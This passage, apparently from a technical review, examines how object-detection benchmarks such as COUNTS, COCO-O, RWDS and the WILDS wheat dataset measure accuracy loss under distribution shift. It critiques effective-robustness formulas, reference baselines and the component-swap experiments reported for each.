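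Small test domains are a more serious problem. The 10% rule reserves about 215 images from the handmade domain, and fewer are left for testing if some go to validation. COUNTS has 564,546 boxes for people but only 275 for footballs. If the footballs were spread evenly, a 10% sample would contain about 27, or two per domain. Since mAP weights all 35 classes equally, the football class contributes up to 2.9 points (100/35) to a domain's score. If a domain's test images contain only one football, a detector could gain or lose nearly three points on that one object.

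The new annotators may have found more footballs than the original boxes suggest, and most classes are much more common than footballs. Still, a gap of about a point between two detectors on the handmade images could easily be noise. The average over six domains is less noisy, but it gives the set of about 215 handmade images the same weight as the set of roughly 2,600 dim ones.

#### Totals and boxes

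The published totals for COUNTS don't agree. The main text gives 222,234 images, but the counts by domain add up to 246,983. The smaller number is almost exactly 90% of the larger one, so it may cover only the training set, though Li and colleagues don't say this. The box totals are harder to reconcile. The main text gives 1,196,114, the counts by domain add up to 1,477,732, and the counts by class add up to 904,970. These discrepancies don't show that the detectors' scores are wrong, but anyone who wants to reproduce the scores should count the images and boxes in the downloaded files.

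Detectors are trained on one set of labels and tested on another. Any mismatch between the two should lower the familiar and unfamiliar scores alike, because the new boxes cover both the validation and test images. It would create a gap between the scores only if the old boxes were worse for some domains than for others. Li and colleagues report that incomplete boxes in the training data did detectors little harm, whereas incomplete boxes in the test data made the results unreliable. This is plausible because training can average out many small mistakes, but a missing box in the test set turns a correct detection into a false positive.

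### Splits along real boundaries

Al-Emadi and colleagues object that it is unclear why anyone would train a detector on sketches and use it on paintings, so they built the three RWDS datasets around shifts that occur in practice. After a flood, for example, an aid agency may need to find damaged buildings in satellite images within days, with no time to label new images and retrain the detector.

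- RWDS-CZ uses images from xView, a public satellite dataset with a resolution of 0.3 metres, and assigns each one to a tropical, dry or temperate climate zone by its coordinates. Of xView's 60 classes, it keeps the 16 that appear often enough in all three zones.
- RWDS-FR compares floods in India with floods in the United States. The task is to box buildings and label them as damaged or undamaged.
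- RWDS-HE has the same task for four hurricanes in North America: Florence, Michael, Harvey and Matthew.

Using coordinates to assign images to climate zones avoids COUNTS's problem with overlapping labels, since each place lies in one zone and nobody has to judge which one dominates the picture. But as Al-Emadi and colleagues point out, places also differ in vegetation, architecture and wealth, so a drop in performance between the tropical and temperate zones isn't simply an effect of climate.

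The images in each domain were divided so that the training, validation and test sets had a similar mix of classes. Images were chosen by going through the classes repeatedly, each time taking the remaining image with the most objects of that class. Three passes supplied training images, then one supplied validation images and one supplied test images. Because this procedure ignores where in the domain an image comes from, training and test images of the same hurricane may show neighbouring streets, which would make testing on the training domain rather easy.

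The experiments cover six types of detector, trained in two ways. Single-source training uses one domain, while multi-source training uses several and leaves one out for the test on unfamiliar data. The table gives mAP for the oldest of the six and for Grounding DINO, a recent detector pre-trained on images with text. "Own" means training only on the test domain, "one other" is the average for detectors trained on a single different domain, and "all others" means training on every domain except the test domain.

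| Test domain | Faster R-CNN: own | One other | All others | Grounding DINO: own | One other | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical | 7.2 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 12.9 | 7.5 | 8.8 |
| Dry | 7.5 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| Temperate | 7.7 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 13.1 | 7.1 | 9.3 |
| Floods, India | 4.5 | 1.3 | – | 6.7 | 3.3 | – |
| Floods, US | 25.5 | 1.8 | – | 31.3 | 10.8 | – |
| Florence | 34.5 | 8.6 | 12.7 | 39.3 | 17.4 | 28.2 |
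| Michael | 18.6 | 6.5 | 8.9 | 24.2 | 9.3 | 12.8 |
| Harvey | 25.1 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 31.0 | 7.7 | 9.4 |
| Matthew | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Al-Emadi and colleagues don't state clearly whether the scores in each row come from the same test images. The scores appear to, because Matthew's familiar scores stay between 1.5 and 3.7 for all six detectors, even when the training data include other hurricanes. This makes sense only if those scores all come from Matthew's very difficult test images. If so, RWDS has an advantage over comparing COCO with COCO-O, because harder test images can't cause a drop within a row.

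A Faster R-CNN trained on US floods scores 25.5 on other images of US floods, while one trained on Indian floods scores 1.8 on the same images, or 93% lower. In the climate dataset, an error analysis found that detectors trained on the tropical zone and tested on the dry zone lost accuracy mainly because they misclassified objects.

Some of these losses probably have causes other than unfamiliar scenery. Faster R-CNN reaches only 4.5 on Indian floods even after training on them, so the Indian images seem to be poor for training, and a detector trained on them might do badly anywhere. Among the hurricanes, 21% of Florence's buildings in the training data are damaged, compared with 82% of Matthew's, so a detector trained on one and tested on the other faces a strong label shift as well as a change in the appearance of houses.

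The amount of training data also varies, which may explain why detectors' scores drop much less on the dry zone than elsewhere. The dry zone has 43,272 training boxes, compared with 117,265 for the tropical zone and 124,717 for the temperate zone. A detector trained on either of the other zones therefore has nearly three times as many training boxes as one trained on the dry zone, which could make up for much of the shift. Grounding DINO scores slightly higher on the dry zone after training on the other two zones (11.0) than after training on the dry zone itself (10.8).

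The same issue affects one of Al-Emadi and colleagues' main conclusions, that training on several domains helps detectors generalise. Every "all others" score in the table is higher than the "one other" score beside it, but adding domains also adds images. The gain for Florence, from 17.4 to 28.2 with Grounding DINO, could come from the variety of hurricanes or from the larger number of damaged houses. Separating the two effects would require comparing a detector trained on, say, 10,000 buildings from a single hurricane with one trained on 10,000 buildings drawn from three.

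### Training on one dataset and testing on another

The easiest way to get a distribution shift is to train a detector on one existing dataset and test it on another. The idea is usually traced to Torralba and Efros's *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), which compared how well recognition models performed on the datasets they were trained on and on other datasets with the same classes. Different teams use different cameras in different places, so the shift is real and often large, but nobody has chosen which differences it includes.

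In *Towards Domain Generalization in Object Detection*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022) first trained detectors on three of four driving datasets and tested them on the fourth, repeating this so that each dataset was the test set once. They drew about the same number of images from each training dataset so that the largest one wouldn't dominate. Faster R-CNN scored 37.1 mAP on BDD100K, 45.2 on Cityscapes, 48.4 on KITTI and 30.3 on Sim10k, which consists of images rendered by a video game. Without scores for detectors trained on each test dataset, we can't tell how much the shift lowered accuracy. The Sim10k score may be low because the images are rendered or because the objects in them are hard for any detector to find.

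Zhang and colleagues grouped pedestrian datasets by the kind of shift they wanted to study. For crowding, they counted CrowdHuman (22.6 people per image) and EuroCity Persons (11.7) as dense, and three datasets with fewer than 10 people per image as sparse. They also separated street scenes filmed for driving research from everything else.

They scored detectors mainly by miss rate, the share of pedestrians that a detector fails to find, averaged over confidence cut-offs that allow between one false alarm per 100 images and one per image. Lower is better. For some datasets they also trained detectors on the test dataset itself, which supplies the reference that the driving comparison lacks. These are the miss rates of Faster R-CNN for pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall and mostly visible:

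| Test dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on sparse datasets | Trained on the other kind of setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroCity Persons (streets) | 12.7% | 24.9% | 21.6% |
| CrowdHuman (not traffic) | 19.1% | 50.8% | 64.5% |

The miss rate rises by 9 percentage points when a detector trained on general scenes is tested on streets, but by 45 when one trained on streets is tested on CrowdHuman's general scenes. This fits the suggestion by Zhang and colleagues that images from outside traffic show people in more varied postures, which would prepare a detector for streets better than street images prepare it for general scenes.

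The groupings do not separate crowding from setting, since two of the three sparse datasets also show streets. The last row allows a more careful comparison because both of its transfer tests trained on the street datasets Caltech and CityPersons plus a third dataset. The 50.8% result came from adding WiderPedestrian, which is sparse and has nothing to do with traffic, and the 64.5% result came from adding EuroCity Persons, which is dense and shows streets. EuroCity Persons helped less despite being denser, which suggests that setting matters more than crowding for CrowdHuman, although the two added datasets also differ in their cameras and labels.

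Cross-dataset tests can change which detector looks best. CrowdDet, a detector designed for crowds, had a lower miss rate than Faster R-CNN when both were trained and tested on EuroCity Persons (9.4% against 12.7%). After training on datasets from outside traffic, it did slightly worse than Faster R-CNN on the same test (22.9% against 21.6%), but after training on the sparse datasets it did better again (21.1% against 24.9%). Zhang and colleagues also proposed a training method, RAPT, which reweights candidate regions to reduce the correlation between features of the object and features of its surroundings. It modestly raised Faster R-CNN's average over the four driving datasets, from 40.3 to 41.4.

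### When datasets label differently

The main weakness of this design is that two datasets rarely share a list of classes, and even classes with the same name may follow different labeling rules. Suppose a detector has learned the class "person", and its test dataset divides people into "pedestrian" and "rider". The test images contain 70 pedestrians and 30 riders, and the detector draws a perfect box around each one. If class names have to match exactly, it scores zero on both classes.

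A simple fix is to translate each predicted name into the closest name on the test dataset's list, which software can do by comparing word meanings. "Person" becomes "pedestrian", so 70 of the 100 boxes are now correct. If the detector is equally confident about pedestrians and cyclists, its precision stays near 0.70 at every level of recall. Its average precision is then about 70 for pedestrians and still zero for riders, for a mean of 35. Although every box is correctly placed, the detector would score 100 only if the two test classes were merged, and merging them removes any test of whether it can tell cyclists from pedestrians.

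Translating class names also leaves the boxes unchanged, so it does not help when one team boxes whole bodies and another boxes only the visible parts. If a team left distant people unlabeled, each one that a detector finds counts as a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues avoided the class-name problem in their pedestrian tests by using a single class, but the datasets still differed in what the annotators had recorded. For example, WiderPedestrian has no labels for the visible part of each person, so Zhang and colleagues could report only an overall miss rate for it.

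Comparing against a detector trained on the test dataset does not solve this problem, because that detector learns the dataset's labelling rules along with its streets and cameras. The rise from 12.7% to 21.6% on EuroCity Persons therefore combines the effects of unfamiliar images and unfamiliar labelling rules. Separating them would require relabelling a sample of both datasets under one set of rules, much as Li and colleagues did for COUNTS's test images.

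## How the loss is measured, and what a drop in score can mean

The benchmarks described so far give each detector at least two scores, one on images similar to its training data and one on images that differ from it. Researchers combine the two scores in several ways, and the method they choose can change which of two detectors looks more robust. Whatever the formula, a lower score on the images that differ may also mean that they are hard for every detector, even one trained on similar images.

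### Absolute drop, relative drop and effective robustness

The absolute drop is the ID score minus the OOD score, and the relative drop is that difference divided by the ID score. The Faster R-CNN that falls from 37.4 mAP on COCO to 16.4 on COCO-O, which has an older standard backbone called ResNet-50, loses 21.0 points, or 56.1% of its COCO score. (Mao and colleagues give 55.7%, slightly less than their own scores imply.)

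Effective robustness (ER) compares the OOD score with the score one would expect from a detector that does equally well on familiar images. To set this expectation, Mao and colleagues fitted a straight line to the COCO and COCO-O scores of 11 classic detectors. The slope was 0.45, which gives the formula

ER = mAP<sub>OOD</sub> − 0.45 × mAP<sub>ID</sub>

For the Faster R-CNN above, the expected COCO-O score is 0.45 × 37.4 = 16.8, so its ER is about −0.4. It does almost exactly as well as its COCO score predicts. With a newer backbone, PVTv2-B2, the same detector scores 45.6 on COCO and 24.85 on COCO-O. The expected score is 20.52, so the ER is about +4.3. The new backbone raised the COCO-O score by 8.4 points, of which 3.7 are expected from the higher COCO score and 4.7 are the gain in ER.

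The three measures can disagree. YOLACT and CenterNet2, two other detectors in the same comparison, show how:

| Measure | YOLACT | CenterNet2 | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO mAP | 30.4 | 56.1 | CenterNet2 |
| COCO-O mAP | 16.8 | 29.5 | CenterNet2 |
| Absolute drop | 13.6 | 26.6 | YOLACT |
| Relative drop | 44.7% | 47.4% | YOLACT |
| Effective robustness | +3.15 | +4.29 | CenterNet2 |

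The absolute drop favours weak detectors, because a detector that scores 10 on COCO can't lose more than 10 points. The relative drop corrects for this. Effective robustness turns out to be closely related to it, because the published formula has no constant term and the expected OOD score is always 45% of the ID score. Rearranging gives

ER = mAP<sub>ID</sub> × (0.55 − relative drop)

A detector therefore has positive ER exactly when it loses less than 55% of its COCO score, but the size of its ER also depends on that score. If two detectors each lose 45%, the one that scores 60 on COCO has an ER of 6 and the one that scores 30 has an ER of 3. This is why CenterNet2 has a higher ER than YOLACT despite losing a slightly larger share of its score.

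Someone who needs a detector for cartoons can ignore all three measures and pick the detector that scores highest on cartoons. Effective robustness is meant for research into whether a new design or training method helps on unfamiliar images by more than its better ordinary accuracy would predict.

### The line in image classification

The measure comes from work on image classifiers. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models. To show why the measure was needed, they described two hypothetical models. One falls from 80% accuracy on the standard test to 75% on shifted images, and the other from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted images but loses 14 points instead of 5, and its small lead may come entirely from being a better classifier in general.

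To separate the two effects, they took 78 standard models, which nobody had trained with robustness in mind, and fitted a line that predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy. If *β* is that line, the effective robustness of a model *f* is

*ρ*(*f*) = acc<sub>2</sub>(*f*) − *β*(acc<sub>1</sub>(*f*))

where acc<sub>1</sub> is its accuracy on the standard test and acc<sub>2</sub> its accuracy on the shifted one.

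A method can raise effective robustness (ER) and still be useless. Under COCO-O's definition, if a detector's score falls from 40 to 20 on COCO and from 18 to 12 on COCO-O, its ER rises from 0 to +3, even though it is worse on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore added a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change a method produces in accuracy on the shifted data. The two measures had opposite signs for classifiers trained to resist deliberately perturbed images. On a test of small changes between neighbouring video frames, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points, but their relative robustness, measured for models with a ResNet-50 design, averaged −8.5 points.

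In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely such lines hold, using more than 3,000 trained models. On many pairs of test sets the fit was nearly perfect. For example, the line explained 99.5% of the variation in OOD accuracy for a re-collected version of CIFAR-10 (a set of tiny photographs in ten classes) and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. On these shifts, changing a model's size, the length of its training or the amount of familiar training data moved the model along the line but not off it. So when a model sits well above such a line, ordinary improvements like these don't explain its extra OOD accuracy.

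### Where the line can mislead

Some shifts have no useful line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues trained models to recognise tumours in tissue images from several hospitals and tested them on images from a new one. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. A line fitted to these results would predict very little, and a model's distance from it would be mostly luck.

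Models with better ID accuracy can even do worse on OOD data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with nuisance features, which are inputs that carry no real information about the answer, can be enough to cause this. Detection datasets often have missing or badly placed boxes, so the same could happen with detectors. But the formal result is for linear classifiers, and on COCO-O, older detectors with higher ID scores also tend to have higher OOD scores.

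The line also depends on which models it is fitted to. On photographs from wildlife cameras, Miller and colleagues found that models pre-trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch. A score "above the line" can therefore reflect the group a model belongs to more than its design. The choice of models also matters on COCO-O. YOLOX-S, a small one-stage detector, scores 40.5 on COCO and 20.6 on COCO-O, a ratio of 0.51, so a line fitted to similar detectors would have a slope of about 0.50 rather than 0.45. With a slope of 0.50, ER becomes +1.6 for YOLACT and +1.5 for CenterNet2, which reverses their order.

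The line may not hold across the full range of scores. SSD, an early one-stage detector, scores 29.5 on COCO, and Cascade R-CNN, a refinement of Faster R-CNN, scores 40.3. EVA, the strongest detector in the comparison, scores 64.2, so the formula has to predict far beyond the range of these older detectors. Scores also can't exceed 100, so they can't follow a straight line indefinitely. By the formula, a detector with a perfect score on COCO should reach only 45 on COCO-O. The classification studies addressed this by rescaling the axes before fitting the line. Taori and colleagues, for example, used the logit scale, which replaces a score *s* with the logarithm of *s*/(100 − *s*) and has no upper or lower limit.

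The choice of scale matters little for the older detectors but more for the newest. On a logit scale, a line through SSD and Cascade R-CNN predicts a COCO-O score of 31.1 for a detector with EVA's COCO score, whereas the published formula predicts 28.9. This 2.2-point difference is small compared with EVA's ER of nearly 29, but many detectors in the comparison have an ER of less than 2, so the scale could determine whether a strong detector with a modest ER appears above the line.

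An effective robustness (ER) near zero doesn't mean that a detector copes well with the shift. The Faster R-CNN with an ER of −0.4 lost 21 points. If all detectors do worse on COCO-O, the slope of 0.45 already accounts for that shared loss, so ER doesn't measure it. ER can be used to rank detectors on a test set, but not to explain why they all do worse there.

### Harder images or unfamiliar ones

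Suppose a detector trained on sunny streets scores 40 on other sunny streets and 20 on foggy ones. The score may have dropped because the detector never trained on fog. Or fog may hide so much that no detector of this kind can do well, however much fog it trained on. We can't tell which from the two scores alone.

A target-trained reference can. It is the score of the same type of detector after training on the target domain, in this case foggy streets. Say that it is 25:

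| Trained on | Tested on | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny streets | Sunny streets | 40 |
| Sunny streets | Foggy streets | 20 |
| Foggy streets | Foggy streets | 25 |

Even a detector trained on fog scores only 25 in fog, 15 points lower than the sunny-street detector scores on sunny streets. Those 15 points are due to the difficulty of fog. The sunny-street detector scores 20 in fog, and only this further 5-point drop is due to the shift. A better method for handling unfamiliar data might recover those 5 points, but recovering the other 15 would require a detector that is better at detecting objects in fog.

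Difficulty can also hide a shift. On the RWDS flood images, the Faster R-CNN trained on Indian floods drops only 2.7 points, from 4.5 on Indian floods to 1.8 on American floods. The one trained on American floods drops 24.2 points, from 25.5 on American floods to 1.3 on Indian floods, so the shift from America to India looks much larger. The order reverses when each detector is compared with the one trained on the test country. The Indian-trained detector is then 23.7 points behind on American floods, while the American-trained detector is only 3.2 points behind on Indian floods. Both losses are large as a share of the target-trained detector's score, but the simple drop from 4.5 to 1.8 makes the first look small.

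The reference is reliable only if it has suitable training data. In the fog example, suppose the researchers had 500 foggy images for training but 50,000 sunny ones. With 50,000 foggy images, the reference score might rise from 25 to 32. Difficulty would then account for 8 points of the drop and the shift for 12, so a reference trained on too little data understates the shift. A reference can also overstate the shift if its training images are near-duplicates of its test images.

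### Wheat fields on different continents

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) base a general recommendation on this reasoning in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with real-world distribution shifts. They argue that, to isolate the effect of a shift, researchers should measure ID performance on the test distribution *P*<sub>te</sub>, not the training distribution *P*<sub>tr</sub>, so that both scores come from the same kind of image. They distinguish several ways to get the ID score, three of which matter most here.

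- Train-to-train means training on *P*<sub>tr</sub> and testing on other data from *P*<sub>tr</sub>. This is the usual method. It needs no labelled training data from the test domain, but it doesn't control for difficulty.
- Test-to-test means training and testing on *P*<sub>te</sub>, which is the target-trained reference in its pure form.
- Mixed-to-test means replacing part of the training set with data from *P*<sub>te</sub>, so that its total size stays about the same, and then testing on the rest of the data from *P*<sub>te</sub>.

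They did not use test-to-test for any of their ten datasets, because a fair comparison needs about as much labelled data from the test domain as from the training domain, and they never had that much. Mixed-to-test is the practical substitute. Its main weakness is that the model has to fit both distributions at once, so it may do worse on *P*<sub>te</sub> than a model trained only on *P*<sub>te</sub>, and the estimated effect of the shift may then be too small.

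One of the ten datasets is a detection task. Plant breeders want to count wheat heads, the grain-bearing tips of the plants, in photographs taken from above. The dataset has 6,515 images from 47 acquisition sessions, each with its own place, time and camera. Koh and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN on 18 sessions in Europe and tested it on 21 in Australia and North America. They scored it by accuracy instead of average precision. For each image, accuracy is

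TP / (TP + FN + FP)

where TP is the number of wheat heads the detector finds (at an IoU threshold of 0.50), FN the number it misses and FP the number of false boxes. They then averaged over the images in each session and over sessions, so that sessions with many images wouldn't dominate. These are the results, averaged over three training runs:

| Comparison | ID accuracy | Accuracy of the Europe-trained detector on the other continents | Gap |
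|---|---|---|---|
| Train-to-train | 77.1 | 51.2 | 25.9 |
| Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |

The second row uses only half of the test images because the other half went into the mixed training set, so the Europe-trained detector's accuracy differs slightly between the rows. The usual comparison gives a gap of about 26 points, and roughly half of that gap remains when both detectors are tested on the same images. The rest seems to arise because the wheat fields in the test images are harder.

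This split is approximate. A detector trained only on Australian and North American wheat might have scored above 63.3, which would make the estimated effect of the shift larger. But Koh and colleagues divided each session at random, so the mixed training set contained pictures taken at the same site and with the same camera as the test pictures. Labelling wheat from elsewhere in Australia would probably help less, so the right reference score for a new field is probably lower. The dataset also can't show how common such losses are, because a large drop was one of the criteria for including a dataset in WILDS.

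The results by session show both effects more clearly than the average. In four sessions from Kansas, the detector with mixed training data reached 68% to 74% accuracy, and the Europe-trained detector scored about 20 to 24 points lower, so these images are fairly easy but unfamiliar. In two sessions from Maricopa, Arizona, even the detector with mixed training data reached only 49% and 35%, which Koh and colleagues attribute to strong contrast and wheat heads hidden under leaves. The Europe-trained detector reached 18% and 16% there, so those images are both hard and unfamiliar. In Saskatoon, Canada, the two detectors were almost level, at 78.3% and 77.1%.

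### What the drops on COCO-O and COUNTS establish

Mao and colleagues report no reference detector trained on the kinds of images in COCO-O, such as sketches and tattoos. The 21-point loss by the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN therefore combines the effects of unfamiliar styles, harder images and any differences in content or labelling.

EVA reaches 57.8 on COCO-O, so the images aren't so hard, or so badly labelled, that every detector must score near 16. But EVA is a far larger model, and its score doesn't show what a small Faster R-CNN would reach after training on thousands of sketches. We would need that Faster R-CNN score, which might be 20 or 35, to tell how much of the drop comes from difficulty.

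Human performance is another check. Taori and colleagues cite experiments in which people were about equally accurate on ImageNet and on a re-collected version of it, which suggests that ambiguous or mislabelled pictures did not cause the classifiers' drop in accuracy on the new version. Mao and colleagues note that people easily recognise many of the objects that detectors miss in COCO-O, but they don't measure human performance. Even if people scored equally well on COCO and COCO-O, some doubt would remain, since a line drawing that is obvious to a person may still give a detector with a fairly small backbone very little usable information.

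Li and colleagues' detector results on COUNTS also lack a reference score from a detector trained on the target domains. Their Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 scores 27.9 on the validation images and a published average of 13.5 on the six held-out domains, a drop of 14.4 points, or 52%. However, the plain mean of the six published domain scores is 14.2, which would make the drop 13.7 points, or 49%.

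Some of the held-out domains would be hard even for a detector trained on them. Occlusion hides pixels that a detector can't recover, however many hidden objects it has trained on, and dim images contain less information than well-lit ones. The scores of 13.9 on occlusion and 14.0 on dim images could reflect poor generalisation or a low limit on what any detector could score, and the published results aren't enough to separate the two.

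COUNTS allows a researcher to retrain the detector with dim images, which could show whether it scores poorly on them because the lighting is unfamiliar or because the images are harder. The researcher would need to remove the same number of other images from training, as in mixed-to-test. A rise in the score on dim images from 14 to 25 would mean that unfamiliar lighting was a serious problem, while a rise to only 16 would mean that most of the apparent failure was due to difficulty. The result would be less certain for the handmade domain, which is much smaller.

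Even without a reference, the drops on both benchmarks show that these detectors work much less well on the new images than on familiar ones, which is what a user needs to know. They also allow comparisons between detectors, because all are tested on the same images. But the drops are weaker evidence for claims about generalisation, such as Li and colleagues' conclusion that significant limitations persist under distribution shift, because part of the drop may come from a general difficulty with detecting dark or hidden objects.

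### What a single mAP score leaves out

A detector can miss objects or detect ones that aren't there, and mAP doesn't distinguish between these errors. Suppose a test set contains 100 pedestrians. One detector finds 50 of them and makes no false detections. Its precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50 and counts as zero after that, so its average precision is 50.5. Another finds all 100 but also outputs 100 false boxes, spread evenly through its ranking, so its precision is 0.50 throughout and its average precision is 50.0. The accuracy measure for wheat heads gives both detectors a score of 0.50 (50/100 and 100/200). In a car, the first detector would miss half the people on the road, while the second would make the car brake repeatedly for pedestrians who aren't there.

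Real detectors with similar scores under shift seem to make different kinds of errors. Faster R-CNN and DETR score 16.4 and 17.1 on COCO-O. Mao and colleagues looked at sample images from the benchmark, drawing only the boxes with a confidence above 0.5. Faster R-CNN missed most of the objects, while DETR found more but also produced boxes with the wrong class or in meaningless places. This is an impression from a few images rather than a count, and a cut-off of 0.5 may be stricter for one detector than for the other.

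A shift can also make a fixed cut-off unsuitable without affecting mAP. If fog halved every confidence score in the earlier example with four dogs, the average precision would not change, but a cut-off of 0.5 would reject all three correct boxes it used to accept. A user who noticed this could fix it by lowering the cut-off. That won't always be enough, since many objects in the edited images of Zlotnikov and colleagues had no well-placed box at any confidence.

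A detector is calibrated if its confidence scores match the real chance that its boxes are correct. For example, about 80% of the boxes it scores near 0.8 are correct. If only half are correct on snowy images, the detector is overconfident there, and any system that acts on its scores will make more mistakes than its designers planned for. Two detectors that rank their boxes identically have the same mAP even if one is calibrated and the other is overconfident. Researchers therefore check calibration separately by grouping boxes by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its precision.

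Averaging over domains also hides differences between them. Faster R-CNN's COCO-O score of 16.4 is an average that includes 25.1 in bad weather (a relative drop of 33%) and 9.8 on sketches (a relative drop of 74%). Yu and colleagues argue that OOD evaluation should identify where a model does well and where it does badly. The weather score is far more useful than the average to someone choosing a detector for outdoor cameras.

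Scores for separate domains are noisier, however, as with the rare footballs in COUNTS. COCO-O's tattoo images average only about 19 boxes per class. The wheat dataset has a more extreme case, an Australian session with only eight test images in the mixed-to-test comparison. Most of the session's images contain no wheat heads. An empty image scores 100% if the detector outputs nothing and 0% if it outputs any boxes, so one false box on an empty image lowers the session's accuracy by 12.5 points. Across three training runs, the Europe-trained detector's accuracy on this session had a standard deviation of 14.4 points.

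Koh and colleagues repeated their training runs and reported the variation between them, whereas the main detector results for COCO-O and COUNTS are single numbers without margins of error. COUNTS does, however, seem to include two set-ups twice by accident. A Faster R-CNN with standard ImageNet pre-training scores 27.9 on validation images and 13.5 on the held-out domains in the comparison of architectures, but 30.1 and 14.1 in the comparison of pre-training methods. The corresponding RetinaNet scores 33.1 and 15.6 in the first comparison and 30.9 and 14.5 in the second, so its lead on validation images shrinks from 5.2 points to 0.8. If the set-ups are the same, a difference of a point or two between designs in COUNTS is weak evidence that one is better.

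## Which parts of a detector and its training affect the loss

To find out which parts of a detector matter most under distribution shift, Mao et al. and Li et al. both took a standard Faster R-CNN, replaced one part at a time, retrained it and compared the scores. They reached nearly opposite conclusions. Mao et al. concluded that the backbone matters most and that DETR's design may reduce robustness. Li et al. concluded that a better head helps two-stage detectors more than a better backbone does, and DETR was one of the stronger detectors in their tests.

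### The same swaps on COCO-O and COUNTS

Both teams started with a ResNet-50 backbone, a neck called FPN and the standard head. They also tried mostly the same replacements.

- Backbones: ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which builds its features from small local filters. ResNet-101 is a deeper version, and ResNeXt-101 splits the filters into parallel groups. Swin-T and PVTv2-B2 are vision transformers, which compare larger regions of the image with one another.
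- Necks: FPN passes information from coarse feature grids to finer ones. PAFPN adds a path in the other direction, and NAS-FPN uses a pattern of connections that an automated search found.
- Heads: Cascade adjusts each box several times under increasingly strict IoU thresholds. SABL locates the four sides of a box separately. Double-Head uses separate branches for naming an object and locating it, and GRoIE combines features from every level of the neck.

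The table gives mAP for Faster R-CNN after each swap, with DETR for comparison.

| Detector | COCO | COCO-O | COUNTS, validation | COUNTS, held-out domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 16.4 | 27.9 | 13.5 |
| Backbone: ResNet-101 | 39.4 | 19.1 | 32.5 | 14.8 |
| Backbone: ResNeXt-101 | 41.2 | 20.0 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| Backbone: Swin-T | 42.5 | 21.1 | 30.8 | 14.2 |
| Backbone: PVTv2-B2 | 45.6 | 24.9 | 30.3 | 14.1 |
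| Neck: PAFPN | 37.5 | 16.8 | 30.9 | 14.0 |
| Neck: NAS-FPN | 38.0 | 15.1 | 29.8 | 13.6 |
| Head: Cascade | 40.3 | 18.2 | 33.9 | 14.9 |
| Head: SABL | 39.9 | 18.0 | 34.7 | 16.2 |
| Head: Double-Head | 40.0 | 18.6 | 30.8 | 14.9 |
| Head: GRoIE | 38.3 | 17.2 | 30.9 | 14.1 |
| DETR | 42.0 | 17.1 | 34.8 | 16.8 |

On COCO-O, changing the backbone helps more than changing the head. Every new backbone adds at least 2.7 points, and PVTv2-B2 adds more than 8, while no new head adds more than 2.2 and NAS-FPN lowers the score. RetinaNet also gains more from the backbone, rising from 16.6 to 25.2 with PVTv2-B2 but only to 17.3 with the best new head. With PVTv2-B2, Faster R-CNN improves from 25.1 to 37.8 in bad weather and from 23.3 to 35.9 on paintings, but only from 10.1 to 13.0 on tattoos.

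Some of this gain may come from the backbones' training rather than their design. Each backbone starts with its own ImageNet weights, and newer backbones usually come with newer training procedures. When Mao and colleagues kept ResNet-50 and changed only its starting weights, using ones from an improved ImageNet training procedure, the COCO-O score rose from 16.4 to 19.0, about as much as when they switched to ResNet-101. They didn't separate the effects of training and design for PVTv2-B2.

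On COUNTS, the evidence that the head matters is much weaker. SABL adds 2.7 points on the held-out domains, but the other three heads add only 0.6 to 1.4, about as much as the new backbones (0.6 to 1.5). The conclusion for two-stage detectors therefore depends largely on SABL. With RetinaNet, SABL adds only 0.5 points and the other two heads lower the score, one of them by 2.5 points. The best backbones add 0.6 points, and ResNeXt-101 lowers the score by 1.2.

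SABL improves the detector on both familiar and unfamiliar images, but it doesn't reduce the share of accuracy that the detector loses either. The unmodified Faster R-CNN keeps 48.4% of its validation score on the held-out domains, and the SABL version keeps 46.7%. Across all 21 versions of Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet that Li and colleagues tested, the share kept on COUNTS ranges from 43% to 49%. On COCO-O, these versions keep between 40% and 57% of their COCO score, and the PVTv2-B2 backbone keeps the most for both detectors. The choice of backbone therefore affects robustness on COCO-O, but no part of the detector has a clear effect on COUNTS.

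### Why the backbone results disagree

One possible explanation is that the benchmarks contain different shifts. Most of COCO-O's domains change the style of the image, while most of COUNTS's held-out domains change the setting or the light, and a better backbone might help more with style. But PVTv2-B2 also helps little on COUNTS's validation images, which come from the same domains as the training images. It raises Faster R-CNN's score by only 2.4 points on those images, compared with 8.2 on COCO, and RetinaNet's by 0.7, compared with 8.1. The choice of held-out domains can't explain these small gains.

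The two benchmarks also have one fairly similar domain, which includes toys and other handmade objects. With PVTv2-B2, Faster R-CNN's score rises from 16.3 to 24.0 on COCO-O's version of this domain but falls from 13.4 to 12.6 on COUNTS's version. The small fall could be noise, because COUNTS has few handmade test images, but a gain as large as the one on COCO-O would probably have shown up.

ImageNet weights don't explain the conflict either. Li and colleagues used them for every detector in this comparison, but Mao and colleagues also used them for the unmodified Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. The two teams may have used different versions of the weights, but nobody has checked.

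The training settings are a more plausible cause. Li and colleagues state in their main text that they followed the best settings from each detector's original publication, but their appendix lists one set of settings for all training: 60 passes through the training images, with an initial learning rate of 0.001 that is reduced at passes 20 and 34. Transformer backbones usually need different settings from ResNets, so using the same ones could have lowered the accuracy of Swin-T and PVTv2-B2, which would explain why they gained so little even on familiar images. Retraining the PVTv2-B2 version on COUNTS with several learning rates would test this, but neither team reports doing so.

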